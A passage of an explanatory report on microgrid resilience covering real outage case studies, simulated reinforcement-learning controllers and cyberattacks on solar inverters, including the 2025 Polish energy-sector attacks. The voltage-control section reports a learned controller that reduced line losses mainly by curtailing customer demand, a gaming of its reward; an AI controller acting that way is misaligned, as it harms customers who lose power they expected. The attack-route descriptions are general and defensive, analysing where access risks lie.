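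The voltage on the main grid swung and then collapsed. The microgrid disconnected, but the abnormal voltage tripped both gas engines, and the hospital lost power. The battery and solar panels powered the control centre, a clinic, a laboratory and part of a nursing home. Operators took three hours to reach the site because traffic was gridlocked and they could not communicate. They found that the batteries for the engines' control system were flat. At about two in the morning they had to shut down most of the main battery's supply because its voltage had fallen too low. The engines did not start until around noon, after an operator ran a temporary cable to the control circuit from another panel.

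| Load | Time without power | Share of the 65-hour grid outage with power |
|---|---|---|
| Control centre (direct current) | none | 100% |
| Clinic, laboratory and part of the nursing home | about 10 hours | 85% |
| Hospital | about 21 hours | 68% |
| Rest of the nursing home | about 23 hours | 65% |

The last row includes four residents who depended on ventilators. The designers had left their part of the nursing home out of the island, and the operators connected it through a bypass at the university's request. Hirose and colleagues credit this connection with saving the residents' lives, but do not explain how the ventilators ran for the 23 hours before it was made.

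The engines kept their fuel supply but could easily have lost it. The tsunami wrecked the city's gas terminal, and the engines ran on gas from a pipeline that crosses the country from Niigata. Operators controlled the microgrid manually during the recovery. It helped during the last two days of the outage, but it gave the hospital no electricity on the first night, when temperatures were below freezing.

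### Hurricane Sandy, 2012

A hurricane gives days of warning, so operators can island a microgrid in advance and avoid an unplanned separation, which is much harder. *Combined Heat and Power* (Hampson, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2013) describes several sites that did this before Sandy hit the northeastern United States in October 2012. Nearly all its cases are combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity, usually from natural gas, and use the waste heat to warm or cool buildings.

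| Site | Equipment | Time on its own power | Interruption | How it islanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Oaks Hospital, New York | five 250 kW gas engines | about 15 days | none reported | disconnected before landfall |
| Salem Community College, New Jersey | three 100 kW microturbines | about 4 days | none reported | disconnected before landfall |
| Greenwich Hospital, Connecticut | two 1,250 kW gas engines, 2 MW backup | about 7 days | 7 seconds | backup generators ran while the engines restarted |
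| Data centre, Manhattan | 65 kW microturbine, battery backup | over 2 days | none | automatic switch, nobody on site |
| Co-op City, New York | 40 MW gas plant | throughout the storm | none reported | not reported |

Co-op City is the largest of these, with more than 60,000 residents. Its plant can produce 40 MW, well above the peak demand of 24 MW. South Oaks could have reconnected after about five days, but the utility asked it to stay separate because the grid was still unstable.

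Princeton University had less margin, because its gas turbine produces 15 MW and the campus can use 27 MW on a hot day. Hampson and colleagues write that the university continued "running normally", but according to the university's *Two years after Hurricane Sandy, recognition of Princeton's microgrid still surges*, the campus was dark for about 20 minutes on the night of 29 October. The utility's power then came back just long enough for staff to restart the turbine. When it failed again, the turbine carried the campus at 13 MW for about two days, with some offices and classrooms switched off. Staff made these decisions themselves. One of the university's energy managers told Microgrid Knowledge, a trade publication, "So we shed load and became an island." It is unclear how long the campus would have stayed dark without the brief return of grid power.

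The Brevoort, an apartment tower in Manhattan, relied less on its staff. *Real-World Performance of a CERTS Microgrid in Manhattan* (Panora, Gehret and colleagues, 2014) reports that four 100 kW heat-and-power units kept the building's electricity, water and heat on during the week of outages. The units can switch between grid and island operation without interruption. They use the CERTS design, which follows fixed local rules similar to droop control.

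Ordinary backup generators did worse at several well-known sites. Hampson and colleagues report that a generator at NYU Langone Medical Center did not work properly, and that Bellevue Hospital's fuel pumps failed after its basement flooded. Both hospitals had to evacuate patients. ICF, the consultancy that led the study, lists poor maintenance, failed pumps and limited fuel as the reasons diesel generators failed in the storm. A plant that runs every day is less likely to have a hidden fault, and one supplied by a gas pipe does not depend on fuel deliveries. But a flooded basement would have stopped a microgrid too, so part of the difference may come from where the equipment was installed.

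The most systematic evidence from Sandy is a survey by New York State's energy research agency, which contacted all 24 heat-and-power sites it had funded in the affected areas. Every plant that lost grid power and had the equipment to run without it did so. But some of the 24 never lost power, others could not run without the grid, and Hampson and colleagues do not say how many were in each group. Even if all 24 had lost grid power and run without it, a true failure rate as high as 12 percent would be consistent with that result at the 95 percent confidence level.

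### Starting without notice: Borrego Springs and Redwood Coast

Borrego Springs is a desert town in California at the end of a long transmission line. San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), its utility, built a microgrid there with diesel generators, batteries and access to a 26 MW solar plant. In 2015 the utility islanded the whole town for nine hours while it repaired the line (KPBS, 2015). Customers lost power for less than ten minutes, during the switch back, according to the utility's account on EnergyTrend. The work was planned in advance and ended at 5:30 in the afternoon, so the operators had time to prepare and had sunlight.

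The microgrid did not supply power during an unplanned outage in June 2021. Borrego Sun's *SDG&E Outage* (2021) reports that another company's generator tests caused a relay in the utility's substation to operate, and the town lost power for about four hours. The microgrid did not start automatically. Staff had to inspect the lines and make a series of safety checks, and the main grid was back by the time the microgrid was ready. In the formula, c was zero for the whole outage even though nothing in the microgrid had broken. The town had lost power for about the same length of time in an average year between 2008 and 2012, according to Energize Innovation's *Demonstrate a utility-owned renewable based community microgrid at Borrego Springs California*.

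The controller at Borrego Springs automatically coordinates its storage with the solar plant's output, but this did not shorten the safety checks. SDG&E (2024) has since described a new 7 MW, 14 MWh battery that will replace diesel as the main power source. At full power the battery lasts two hours, so getting through a long outage at night would still depend on how far the town can cut its electricity use.

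The Redwood Coast Airport Microgrid in northern California has a much better record with sudden outages. *Redwood Coast Airport Microgrid* (Zoellick, Carter and Lehman, 2026) reports 63 islanding events with seamless transitions in 38 months, including one during a magnitude 6.4 earthquake. A 2.2 MW solar array and an 8.87 MWh battery supply 19 customers, including an airport and a Coast Guard station. Switching is automatic, so customers benefit from the microgrid even in short outages.

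The 63 events lasted only 71.8 hours in total, an average of a little over an hour each. The battery alone could carry the customers' combined peak load of 330 kW for nearly 27 hours, so these events are good evidence that the switching works but weak evidence of how the microgrid would handle a week of winter cloud with the grid down. Calculating a success rate for islanding would also require the number of failed attempts.

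### When the main generator breaks

Ocracoke, an island off North Carolina, lost its connection to the mainland in July 2017 when a construction company cut the transmission cable. Its microgrid, then a few months old, had a 3 MW diesel generator, a 500 kW, 1 MWh battery, 15 kW of solar panels, and remote control of about 175 thermostats and 50 water heaters. Utility Dive reports that the diesel generator failed early in the outage. This removed nearly all the supply, because the battery could run for only two hours at full power and the solar panels were tiny.

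The utility brought in two 2 MW generators. Together they had more capacity than the failed 3 MW generator, but the island's control system was not set up to coordinate with them across its three circuits, so the utility could not run the microgrid as planned. Residents got power back quickly and the water plant kept working. However, officials had evacuated the tourists, who push summer demand to 6 MW. Even if it had worked, the 3 MW generator would have covered only about half of that peak.

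In Utility Dive's summary, the lights stayed on. That is roughly fair for year-round residents, but a visitor who had to leave or a business that lost a week of its short season would probably describe the episode differently.

### Florida, Puerto Rico and Ukraine

The evidence from the 2024 hurricanes in Florida is mostly anecdotal. National Geographic's *Going Off the Grid to Deal With Climate Disasters* (2026) quotes a resident of Hunters Point, a planned community of 86 homes in the town of Cortez, each with rooftop solar panels and a battery in the garage. He said that his house never lost power in hurricanes Helene and Milton, while his sister's house nearby was damaged and without power. This is one household's experience, though it may well be typical of the community. New homes also tend to survive storms better than old ones, and a battery is no use in a flooded house. Home batteries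 normally switch on automatically, following fixed rules.

Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some customers waited most of a year for power. The U.S. Department of Energy says that heat-and-power plants kept a number of critical facilities running through Maria and two other hurricanes that year, but it gives no success rate. NREL has analysed scenarios in which parts of the island's grid separate into microgrids and larger "minigrids". Many households have bought solar panels and batteries since Maria, and the island has had several more total blackouts. A survey of how many of those batteries worked during those blackouts, and for how long, would be much more useful than another scenario.

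Ukraine is a different kind of test because an attacker chooses the targets. Since October 2022, Russia has repeatedly struck power stations and large substations, and hospitals and water utilities have relied on diesel generators, gas engines and batteries. Spreading generation over many small sites reduces how much one missile can destroy, but generators still need fuel, and Russia has also attacked the gas system. Batteries work well during rotating cuts of a few hours because they can recharge in between, but not during outages lasting several days. Most of this equipment is conventional backup that staff or an automatic switch can start, and much of it serves a single building rather than a network. Site-by-site records like the one from Sendai are scarce, presumably partly because they would help Russia choose its next targets.

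### How much the controls contributed

None of these accounts describes a learned controller keeping the power on. Operators took the critical steps at Sendai and Princeton, and automatic systems following fixed rules did so at the Brevoort, the Manhattan data centre and Redwood Coast. Borrego Springs coordinated storage with solar output to some extent. The energy came from local engines, turbines, panels and batteries, with piped gas fuelling some of the generators, so these cases are not evidence for AI control.

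Better software could not have prevented most of the failures either. Software cannot start an engine whose control batteries are flat or repair a broken diesel generator. Ocracoke may be an exception because a controller that could adapt to unfamiliar generators might have made better use of the replacements, but an engineer with time to change the settings could have done the same.

### Selective reporting and missing comparisons

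People who write up microgrids tend to look for the ones that worked. Carlson and Hedman (2004) state in *Assessing the Benefits of On-Site Combined Heat and Power* that, after the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, they set out to contact sites whose plants had kept running and to document the benefits. The blackout area had 446 heat-and-power sites. They targeted 193 and got detailed information from twelve. Nine of the twelve kept running, one was down for maintenance, and two could not operate without the grid.

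Nine of the twelve sites with known outcomes worked, or 75 percent, but nobody knows what happened at the other 181 targeted sites. The true share could be anywhere from 5 percent, if all of those failed, to 98 percent, if they all worked. It is surely well inside that range, but the study's data aren't enough to narrow it down.

Retellings also tend to overstate how well microgrids performed. Hirose and colleagues describe an "uninterrupted supply of electricity" at Sendai, though the timeline in the same document has the hospital out for 21 hours. Microgrid Symposiums' *Sendai Microgrid* shortens this to a loss of "a few hours". Microgrid Knowledge's *Princeton University Microgrid, Which Once Overcame a Tropical Cyclone* (2026) omits Princeton's 20-minute blackout, at least in its opening summary, which describes the campus as "riding through" the storm. Some errors understate performance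 instead. Hampson and colleagues credit Salem Community College with 47.5 hours of islanded operation, but the start and end times they give are 95.5 hours apart.

Even an accurate success rate would not measure how much a microgrid adds, because most hospitals and data centres would have some backup anyway. Suppose the 200 kW site from the start of this section would otherwise have had a diesel generator that works in 85 percent of outages and covers 60 percent of the load. The expected unserved energy with the generator is 9,600 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.60) = 4,704 kWh. The microgrid reduces unserved energy by 6,912 kWh compared with no backup, but by only 2,016 kWh compared with the generator. A fair test would compare microgrids with similar buildings that had only conventional backup in the same storm, and count the hours and loads served at both. National Geographic cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate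 of more than 5,000 microgrids in the United States alone, which should be enough for such a study.

### Cost, and who is outside the boundary

Hampson and colleagues estimated in 2013 that seamless islanding adds $45 to $170 per kilowatt to the cost of a plant, or $9,000 to $34,000 for a 200 kW plant. White (2026) reports in *Solar, Storage, and the Day the Grid Goes Dark* that US customers averaged 11 hours of interruptions in 2024, and that major events caused 80 percent of that time. If the 200 kW site lost power for 11 hours every year and its microgrid supplied 72 percent of the energy lost, it would provide about 15,800 kWh during outages over ten years. The switching equipment would cost between $0.57 and $2.15 per kilowatt-hour supplied, excluding generators and fuel, which a hospital would be willing to pay but many households would not.

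Heat-and-power plants can afford this because they earn money every day. Co-op City's plant saves residents at least $15 million a year, according to a city government estimate, and New York University's plant cut the university's energy bills by $5 million a year, according to POWER Magazine's *New York University Cogeneration Plant, New York City*. Redwood Coast also sells power and grid services, but Zoellick and colleagues conclude that its costs exceed the benefits it can turn into money. It delivered at most about 24 MWh during outages in 38 months, less than three full charges of its battery. Jackie Baum of EPRI, quoted in *Microgrids must push beyond pilots, into everyday grid operations* (Wilden, 2026), argues that microgrids should work for the grid on ordinary days because "the majority of the time, the power is on".

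Somebody also has to decide which buildings a microgrid will power. In the 2003 blackout, Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx kept treating patients and its plant still cooled the buildings around it, but those buildings had no electricity. Elderly neighbours came to sit in the hospital's air-conditioned lobbies. Customers of California's three big private utilities helped pay, through a public research fund, for the Redwood Coast microgrid, which protects 19 customers. The project also produced rules and contracts that other communities can use, though Zoellick and colleagues still see large barriers to copying it.

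After Hurricane Ida in 2021, which a coroner's report linked to 19 deaths, many of them from heat, local groups and governments in New Orleans began to install solar panels and batteries at churches and community buildings that anyone can enter. National Geographic reports that they plan 85 of these sites, where people can get food and medical care and charge their phones during a blackout. The sites back up far less power than wiring up whole neighbourhoods would, but they serve people who could never afford the five-figure cost of equipping a house.

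## How learned controllers run microgrids, and what they add

The argument for learned controllers is that a microgrid with many batteries, solar panels and flexible loads faces too many combinations of weather, demand and faults for an engineer to write a good rule for each. A controller trained by reinforcement learning instead learns its control rule by trial and reward. Most evidence of how well learned controllers work comes from simulation.

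*Fusion of Microgrid Control with Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (She, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to add a learned rule to an existing control system. The rule can tune an ordinary controller's settings, add a correction to its output, or replace it. In the two-inverter island described earlier, the learned rule could choose the droop slope m, shift the droop line up or down, or set the inverter's output directly. With the first two, droop control keeps running, so the inverters still share the load if the learned rule stops, provided its last setting was sensible.

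### One battery, one learned controller

*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (Wu, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to the slower task of deciding when five batteries in a simulated microgrid should charge and discharge on a day when a typhoon may cut off the main grid. Each battery has its own learned controller, called an agent. Every 15 minutes, each agent receives 18 numbers: its battery's charge, the time left until disconnection is most likely, and 16 that summarise current and forecast solar output and load over two hours.

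The agent's action is a single number, the power at which the battery charges or discharges. A neural network produces a value u between −1 and 1, and a formula converts it to a power the battery can accept at that moment:

P = P_low + (u + 1) · (P_high − P_low) / 2

One of the batteries holds 6 MWh, can charge or discharge at up to 2 MW, and has to stay between 10 and 90 percent full. At 85 percent it has room for 0.3 MWh, so for the next 15 minutes it can charge at no more than 1.2 MW. P_high is then 1.2 and P_low is −2, where negative means discharging. An output of u = 1 charges the battery at 1.2 MW, and u = 0 discharges it at 0.4 MW. No output from the network can overcharge the battery.

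The reward at each step is the negative of that step's cost. Wu and colleagues charged the agent $0.20 per MWh for battery wear, $0.30 for exchanging power with the main grid, $0.50 for running a generator and $1.50 for shedding load. Real prices are far higher, so only the ratios matter. Shedding a megawatt-hour costs the agent five times as much as buying one, and whoever sets that ratio decides how much blackout the controller should accept to save money.

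The agents control only the batteries. The generators follow a fixed formula, and load shedding covers any remaining shortfall by cutting the same share from every customer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this gives critical loads no priority.

Training took 400 simulated days. At each step the simulator computes the power flows and the reward, and the program stores the result. Each agent has two networks during training: an actor, which produces the action, and a critic, which estimates the total future reward Q that will follow from it. The program corrects the critic by comparing its estimate with a target:

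y = r + γ · Q(next state, next action)

Here r is the reward just received and γ, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the critic's estimate was −30, the step brought a reward of −2, and the estimate for the next step is −25. The target is −2 + 0.99 × (−25) = −26.75, so the program raises the estimate slightly. It then adjusts the actor towards actions for which the critic gives higher estimates.

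The device needs only the actor and the small network that summarises the forecasts. Judging by the layer sizes, these have roughly 20,000 parameters in total. A controller of this kind doesn't learn while it runs a battery, and its parameters change only when somebody retrains it. Controllers that keep learning in use are much harder to verify.

### Several controllers with partial views

The five agents share one grid, so the result of each agent's action depends on what the others do. The general model for this is a partially observable stochastic game:

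⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, Ω, {rᵢ}, ρ, γ⟩

Here, I is the set of agents and S is the set of possible states of the whole grid. Agent i can take the actions in Aᵢ and receives observations from Oᵢ. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. Ω gives the probability of each observation, including sensor errors. Agent i's reward is rᵢ, ρ describes the starting states, and γ is the discount from the previous formula. Each agent needs a policy, a rule that turns its own past observations into an action, and tries to maximise the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

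If all the agents have the same reward, the model is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses this model for solar inverters. Batteries with different owners may have conflicting rewards, and then there may be no set of policies that is best for every owner.

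Training is difficult because T depends on every agent's actions, so when the other agents change their policies, the grid responds differently to the same action by agent i. The usual remedy is to train the agents jointly but run them separately. During training, each critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents, so it can distinguish a shortfall caused by battery 1 from one caused by battery 3 being empty. The critics are not used after training, and each actor runs on its own inputs.

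Those inputs often require communication. Kandukuri, Liu and colleagues describe the agents in *Multi-Agent Deep RL for Three-Phase Voltage Control and Balancing in Distribution Systems* as fully distributed once trained, but each agent receives the others' previous actions and an average measured across the whole network. In Wang and colleagues' version, inverters in the same region share their measurements. A broken link would leave such controllers with old or missing data but would not affect droop control.

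Joint training also requires someone to collect all the agents' data. Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, argue that infrastructure operators often cannot pool their data and that agents should train separately too, exchanging only summaries with their neighbours. For example, an agent could average its neural network's parameters with those of its neighbours, much as secondary controllers average their frequency shifts.

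Ding and Pournaras identify two main obstacles. The first is credit assignment. If the voltage improves just after a battery absorbs reactive power, local measurements don't show the battery's controller whether the battery or a neighbour caused the improvement. The second is that training would depend on messages that may arrive late or not at all. They expect a system trained this way to degrade gracefully when parts fail. That is plausible, but their position paper has no experiments, test system or baselines. Agents that train on a live grid would also have to try actions with unknown effects, which could do harm there but not in a simulator.

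### What adaptation can buy

Suppose an islanded microgrid has a steady load of 200 kW, or 4.8 MWh a day. Its solar panels supply 2.4 MWh a day and its battery holds 2 MWh. The average shortfall is 100 kW, so a full battery lasts about 20 hours. If the controller cuts the load to 100 kW, daily supply equals daily use, and the microgrid can run for as long as solar output doesn't fall (ignoring battery losses).

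A fixed rule could do this by disconnecting 100 kW whenever the main grid fails. But in an eight-hour outage, the rule would needlessly leave 800 kWh unserved, since a full battery can carry the whole load for ten hours even at night. A better controller would match the cut to the expected length of the outage.

Average supply can overstate the load a microgrid can carry through an outage. Suppose an outage starts at sunset and lasts 48 hours, and the panels produce 200 kW for twelve hours a day. A battery holding 2 MWh and two days of sun provide 6.8 MWh, an average of 142 kW over the outage. But a steady 142 kW load would drain the battery about seven hours into the second night, before the panels start producing again. The highest steady load the microgrid can carry for the full 48 hours is about 122 kW.

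An ordinary optimiser with a forecast can find that figure by stepping through the hours, so planning accounts for all of the benefit here. Learning might add something if nobody has an accurate model of the grid, if there are too many devices to optimise in time, or if the length of the outage is very uncertain. To test this, researchers have to compare a learned controller with an optimiser that has the same information.

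### The typhoon study's results

Wu and colleagues compared their method with four others on a standard test network of 33 buses, or connection points. The network had five batteries, six solar plants, five generators and twenty loads. The test used 16 days of data from July and August 2022, with outages lasting three to four hours.

| Method | Average cost per day | Average load shed per day |
|---|---|---|
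| Fixed rule that keeps batteries about half full | $41.51 | about 0 |
| Conventional optimiser | $35.06 | 4.12 MW |
| One learned controller for all five batteries | $37.71 | 2.94 MW |
| MAPPO, another multi-agent method | $35.64 | 0.96 MW |
| Wu and colleagues' method | $35.18 | 1.72 MW |

Wu and colleagues state that their method beats every baseline on cost, but the optimiser was slightly cheaper. The fixed rule and MAPPO both shed less load. The method is a compromise whose merit depends on the value of lost load. If the shedding figures are really in megawatt-hours, the table has enough data to recalculate the costs at other penalties. Their method is cheapest only when a lost megawatt-hour costs between about $1.55 and $2.10, or five to seven times the grid price. Above that range MAPPO is cheapest, up to about $7.60, or 25 times the grid price. Beyond that the fixed rule is cheapest,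 and a hospital would surely value its supply at more than $7.60 per megawatt-hour.

This calculation assumes that the controllers would behave the same way under a different penalty. Retraining them might not change much. When Wu and colleagues raised the penalty from $0.15 to $30, average shedding fell only from 3.4 to 2.84 MW per day. The test was also easy for the fixed rule, because half-full batteries are enough for a four-hour outage but would not have lasted the 65 hours at Sendai.

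The methods also used different information. The agents were given the times when disconnection was most likely, whereas the optimiser apparently did not account for outages and the fixed rule used no forecasts. Some of the agents' advantage over the optimiser in load shedding therefore probably comes from this extra information. An optimiser given the same outage probabilities would have been a much stronger baseline.

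Wu and colleagues also tested the method with 15 percent less solar power and 15 percent more load than forecast, and shedding rose to 2.77 MW per day. When three of the five agents failed, the average cost rose to $37.95, but shedding fell slightly, to 1.55 MW. They credit the remaining agents' ability to adapt locally. That would explain why performance held up but not why shedding fell, which may have happened because the failed batteries held more charge when the outage came. On a 14-bus network with loops, where power can take several paths, the method did much worse, with a highest daily cost of $241.90, compared with $42.17 on the original network.

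### Voltage control since 2021

Wang and colleagues' 2021 benchmark gave researchers a common test for voltage control. In it, agents adjust the reactive power of solar inverters every three minutes to keep the voltage within 5 percent of nominal while wasting little energy. The three simulated networks have 6, 22 and 38 agents and use demand data from Portugal and solar data from Belgium and its neighbours.

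Wang and colleagues tested seven learning algorithms and concluded that learned control "fails to outperform droop control significantly" and was sometimes worse, though they noted that their droop setting may not have been the best one. Their supplementary material describes a summer day at one bus of the largest network, where only droop kept the voltage in range. The agents and a central optimiser both failed between 10:00 and 14:00, when solar output was highest. Results also depended heavily on the shape of the penalty for deviating from the target voltage, even though the goal was the same.

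Researchers have continued to use the benchmark. *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024) tested a new method over longer periods on its two larger networks, and *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used all three networks to test how robust several algorithms are.

In a newer benchmark, learned controllers did slightly better than droop. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, trained agents for twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads on a 141-bus network. Average losses were 197.4 kW with the agents, 203.1 kW with droop and 205.2 kW with no control. The agents therefore saved 5.7 kW compared with droop, or about 137 kWh a day. The voltage stayed within limits even with no control, so this setup barely tested voltage control. When Pan and colleagues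 narrowed the permitted range, the voltage was outside it for 4.9 of the day's 48 half-hour steps with the agents, 6.0 with droop and 8.7 with no control. A variant trained with explicit safety constraints did worse than droop on both losses and voltage.

Another of their tests shows why the reward matters. A single learned controller managed six flexible loads on a 33-bus network and cut losses by 34 percent, while droop control cut them by less than 1 percent. But the learned controller curtailed about 17 MWh of demand a day and shifted another 11 MWh, whereas droop control curtailed and shifted well under 1 MWh. The reward counted only network losses, and lines lose less energy when customers use less, so the controller saved about 1 MWh a day in losses by curtailing demand.

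Many papers do not compare their controllers with a strong baseline. Kandukuri and colleagues reduced voltage violations on a 13-bus network from 13.2 per simulated day to zero, but their baseline only balances the three phases and does not regulate voltage. Their agents also raised the average imbalance between phases from zero to 2.37 percent, with peaks above the 3 percent threshold cited in the paper. *Attention-Enabled Hierarchical Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Voltage Control* (Riaz, Sajjad and Akmal, 2026) reports 84 to 99 percent fewer violations than other learned controllers, but this does not show how its method compares with well-tuned droop.

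Studies of battery scheduling have similar weaknesses. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) compares its microgrid agent only with random actions and simple fixed rules. *Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (2026) acknowledges that its controller was trained once, evaluated on the training data and not compared with other controllers under the same conditions.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

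Forecasting is the most established use of machine learning in power systems. Utilities and solar operators routinely use learned forecasts of demand and output. A poor forecast costs money, but reserves and droop control can usually absorb the error. Commercial scheduling software for batteries often passes learned forecasts to a conventional optimiser, so a product that includes "AI" does not necessarily use reinforcement learning to choose actions.

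Learned controllers that choose the schedule themselves are mostly at the research stage. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) finds that most studies of reinforcement learning for connected devices stop at simulation. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) validates its household controller in what it calls a real-world scenario, but the test uses recorded Italian solar, price and consumption data, not a controller running in an actual house.

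No well-documented microgrid in regular service seems to use reinforcement learning in place of droop for fast control. Companies publish little about their controllers, so the lack of documentation is only weak evidence that none exists. But an engineer would have little reason to risk replacing droop, which already works without communication, for measured gains of a few percent.

Evidence on language-model agents is even thinner. They could plausibly help operators interpret alarms or draft schedules, and Pan and colleagues suggest using them to build simulated test environments from written requirements. But a model that takes seconds to respond cannot stabilise an islanded microgrid whose frequency falls by 1 Hz in 0.4 seconds when a pump starts.

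Heating and cooling of buildings offers more field experience. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11 percent of reinforcement-learning studies included tests in a real building. It also reports that, over a two-month cooling season, one learned controller improved temperature control by 68 percent compared with the best rule-based controller, without using more energy.

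### From the simulator to the field

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a heat network at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. Every three minutes, the controller chose new settings for two heat-and-power units, a boiler and a heat store. It ran the real equipment stably, but performed significantly worse than in simulation.

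The team had calibrated the simulator with measurements from the factory, but its totals over two days were still off by 6 percent for electricity and 5 percent for gas. Several fitted parameters also ended up at the edge of their permitted range, a sign that something in the model or the measurements was wrong. Training can make such errors worse, because it favours actions that score well in the simulator, even when they do so only because the simulator is wrong. The factory's equipment also changes with age, so even a good simulator needs updating, and the controller may need retraining.

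Microgrid simulators leave out much of what went wrong in real outages. Wu and colleagues' model omits reactive power and assumes that batteries lose about 0.1 percent of the energy when charging and again when discharging, while real ones lose several percent. It runs in 15-minute steps, so it cannot show whether the frequency stays stable in the first second after the microgrid separates from the main grid. The simulated microgrid also islands successfully every time, unlike the real one at Sendai.

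If the heat store's temperature left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the old rules replaced the Darmstadt controller until the temperature was back in range. Conventional controllers ran the pumps, valves and basic temperature regulation throughout. Handing over to the old rules works for a heat store because its temperature changes slowly enough. In an islanded microgrid, the frequency can leave its safe range in a fraction of a second, so droop control has to be running already when the learned controller makes a mistake.

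## How attackers reach large numbers of small devices

An attacker can disrupt a microgrid without fooling its learned controller, by logging in to a battery that accepts remote commands and sending it one. The same attack works on solar inverters, heat pumps and car chargers, and sometimes a single login gives access to thousands of them. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can enter or influence it. For a small device, many of those points are in the offices and data centres of companies its owner has never dealt with.

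### Routes to a device

*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a report by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe, examines who can control solar plants remotely. For plants below 1 MW, this usually includes the inverter's manufacturer, outside services such as smart-home apps, and any aggregator, a company that pools many small devices and sells their combined output or flexibility. Installers can generally access the systems they installed. Owners normally get only basic functions, so a household may have less control over its own inverter than several companies do.

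Larger plants restrict access more tightly. Technicians connect through a gateway, and the manufacturer usually loses direct access once the plant is running, although it still supplies software updates.

| Route | What the attacker breaks into | What one success can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Local network | the home or site network | devices at one site |
| Remote-access gateway | the firewall or modem that lets technicians in | one site, or every site with the same password |
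| Installer or service company | a maintenance account | that company's customers |
| Aggregator | the system that sends output commands | the aggregator's fleet |
| Manufacturer's cloud | the servers, or one administrator's account | up to every connected device of that make |
| Software update | the process that builds and sends updates | every device that installs the update |
| Supply chain | a part or program, before the device is sold | every device that contains it |

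The International Energy Agency's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) describes the last two routes only as possibilities. It reports no case in which anyone used them against inverters.

Malicious software updates are a greater concern than malicious commands. The owner can stop further commands by disconnecting the device from the internet, but altered software stays on the device and can remove the limits that would have blocked a harmful command. Even droop control, which needs no communication, runs as software in the inverter, so anyone who can replace that software can change the droop slope or remove droop control entirely.

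### One account, many devices

In 2021 DIVD, a Dutch group of volunteers who look for security flaws and report them, began investigating Solarman, a Chinese platform for managing solar inverters. According to DIVD (2022), someone with access to one administrator account could in theory have downloaded the inverters' software, modified it and sent the modified version back to them. Solarman did not answer DIVD's messages and changed the login details only after the Chinese and Dutch national cybersecurity agencies stepped in, more than a year after the research began.

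DIVD has kept finding such problems. Its *Dutch energy sector, we have a cloud problem* (2026) counts more than 80 published flaws in home energy devices and the platforms behind them. An attacker could have used a few of these to take over and shut down every device a manufacturer had sold. DIVD says some manufacturers fix flaws promptly, while others don't take responsibility for them.

The size of a manufacturer's fleet therefore matters. DNV counts about 350 GW of inverters shipped to Europe between 2015 and 2023, including 114 GW from Huawei, 54 GW from Sungrow and 30 GW from Germany's SMA. It assumes that a manufacturer can reach 70 percent of its inverters, and concludes that seven companies could each control more than 10 GW and thirteen more than 5 GW. (Applying 70 percent to the shipment figures gives six and twelve, which hardly changes the picture.)

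For Huawei, 70 percent would be about 80 GW. This probably overstates the capacity it could command directly, because large plants make up roughly a third of Europe's solar capacity and DNV says manufacturers usually can't reach those plants directly. If Huawei's sales follow the same split, the figure falls to about 52 GW. These figures are estimates of how much capacity a manufacturer, or somebody who broke into its servers, could control, and are not evidence that any manufacturer intends to do so.

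The concentration of inverter manufacturing in one country is a separate problem. China had around 80 percent of the world's capacity in 2025, according to the IEA. A criminal would still have to break into each Chinese company separately, but the Chinese government could perhaps order several to act at once. Spreading solar panels across many owners does not reduce either risk.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

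In the last days of 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a large heat-and-power plant and a manufacturing company. The fullest account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, published in January 2026. It compares the attacks to arson because the attackers demanded no ransom and destroyed what they could.

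Every farm had the same kind of gateway, a combined firewall and entry point for remote maintenance. All were reachable from the internet and let users log in without a second check such as a code from a phone. The attackers reset the gateways afterwards, which erased most of the logs, so CERT Polska could not determine exactly how they got in. It notes that companies in the industry often reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites. If they did so here, one stolen password could have given the attackers access to several farms.

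Inside, the attackers found equipment that still had its factory passwords. They loaded corrupted software onto some controllers and deleted the files on others. They also reset the converters that link the farms' equipment to the grid operator and gave them unreachable addresses, which slowed the repairs. The attackers automated at least part of this.

The damage left the distribution companies unable to monitor the farms or control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity because turbines and solar inverters run on their own local controls, and the attackers had destroyed the devices that relay measurements and commands. CERT Polska believes that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but that losing all 30 farms would not have affected the stability of the Polish grid at the time. Losing 300 farms on a windy night, when they supply much more of the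 country's power, could affect it.

Some operator computers at the farms had the default password and others did not, which makes the attack close to a controlled experiment on the effect of changing the password. On the computers with a different password, the attackers tried to guess it, failed, and did no damage.

The heat-and-power plant, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, fared better, through luck or better defences. Intruders had been in its network on and off since the spring. When they launched their file-destroying program, security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines.

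### From a wind farm to a power station

A second, smaller heat-and-power plant was attacked that morning, and its staff at first blamed contractors doing maintenance. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026 after more than three months of work, traces the attack to one of the wind farms.

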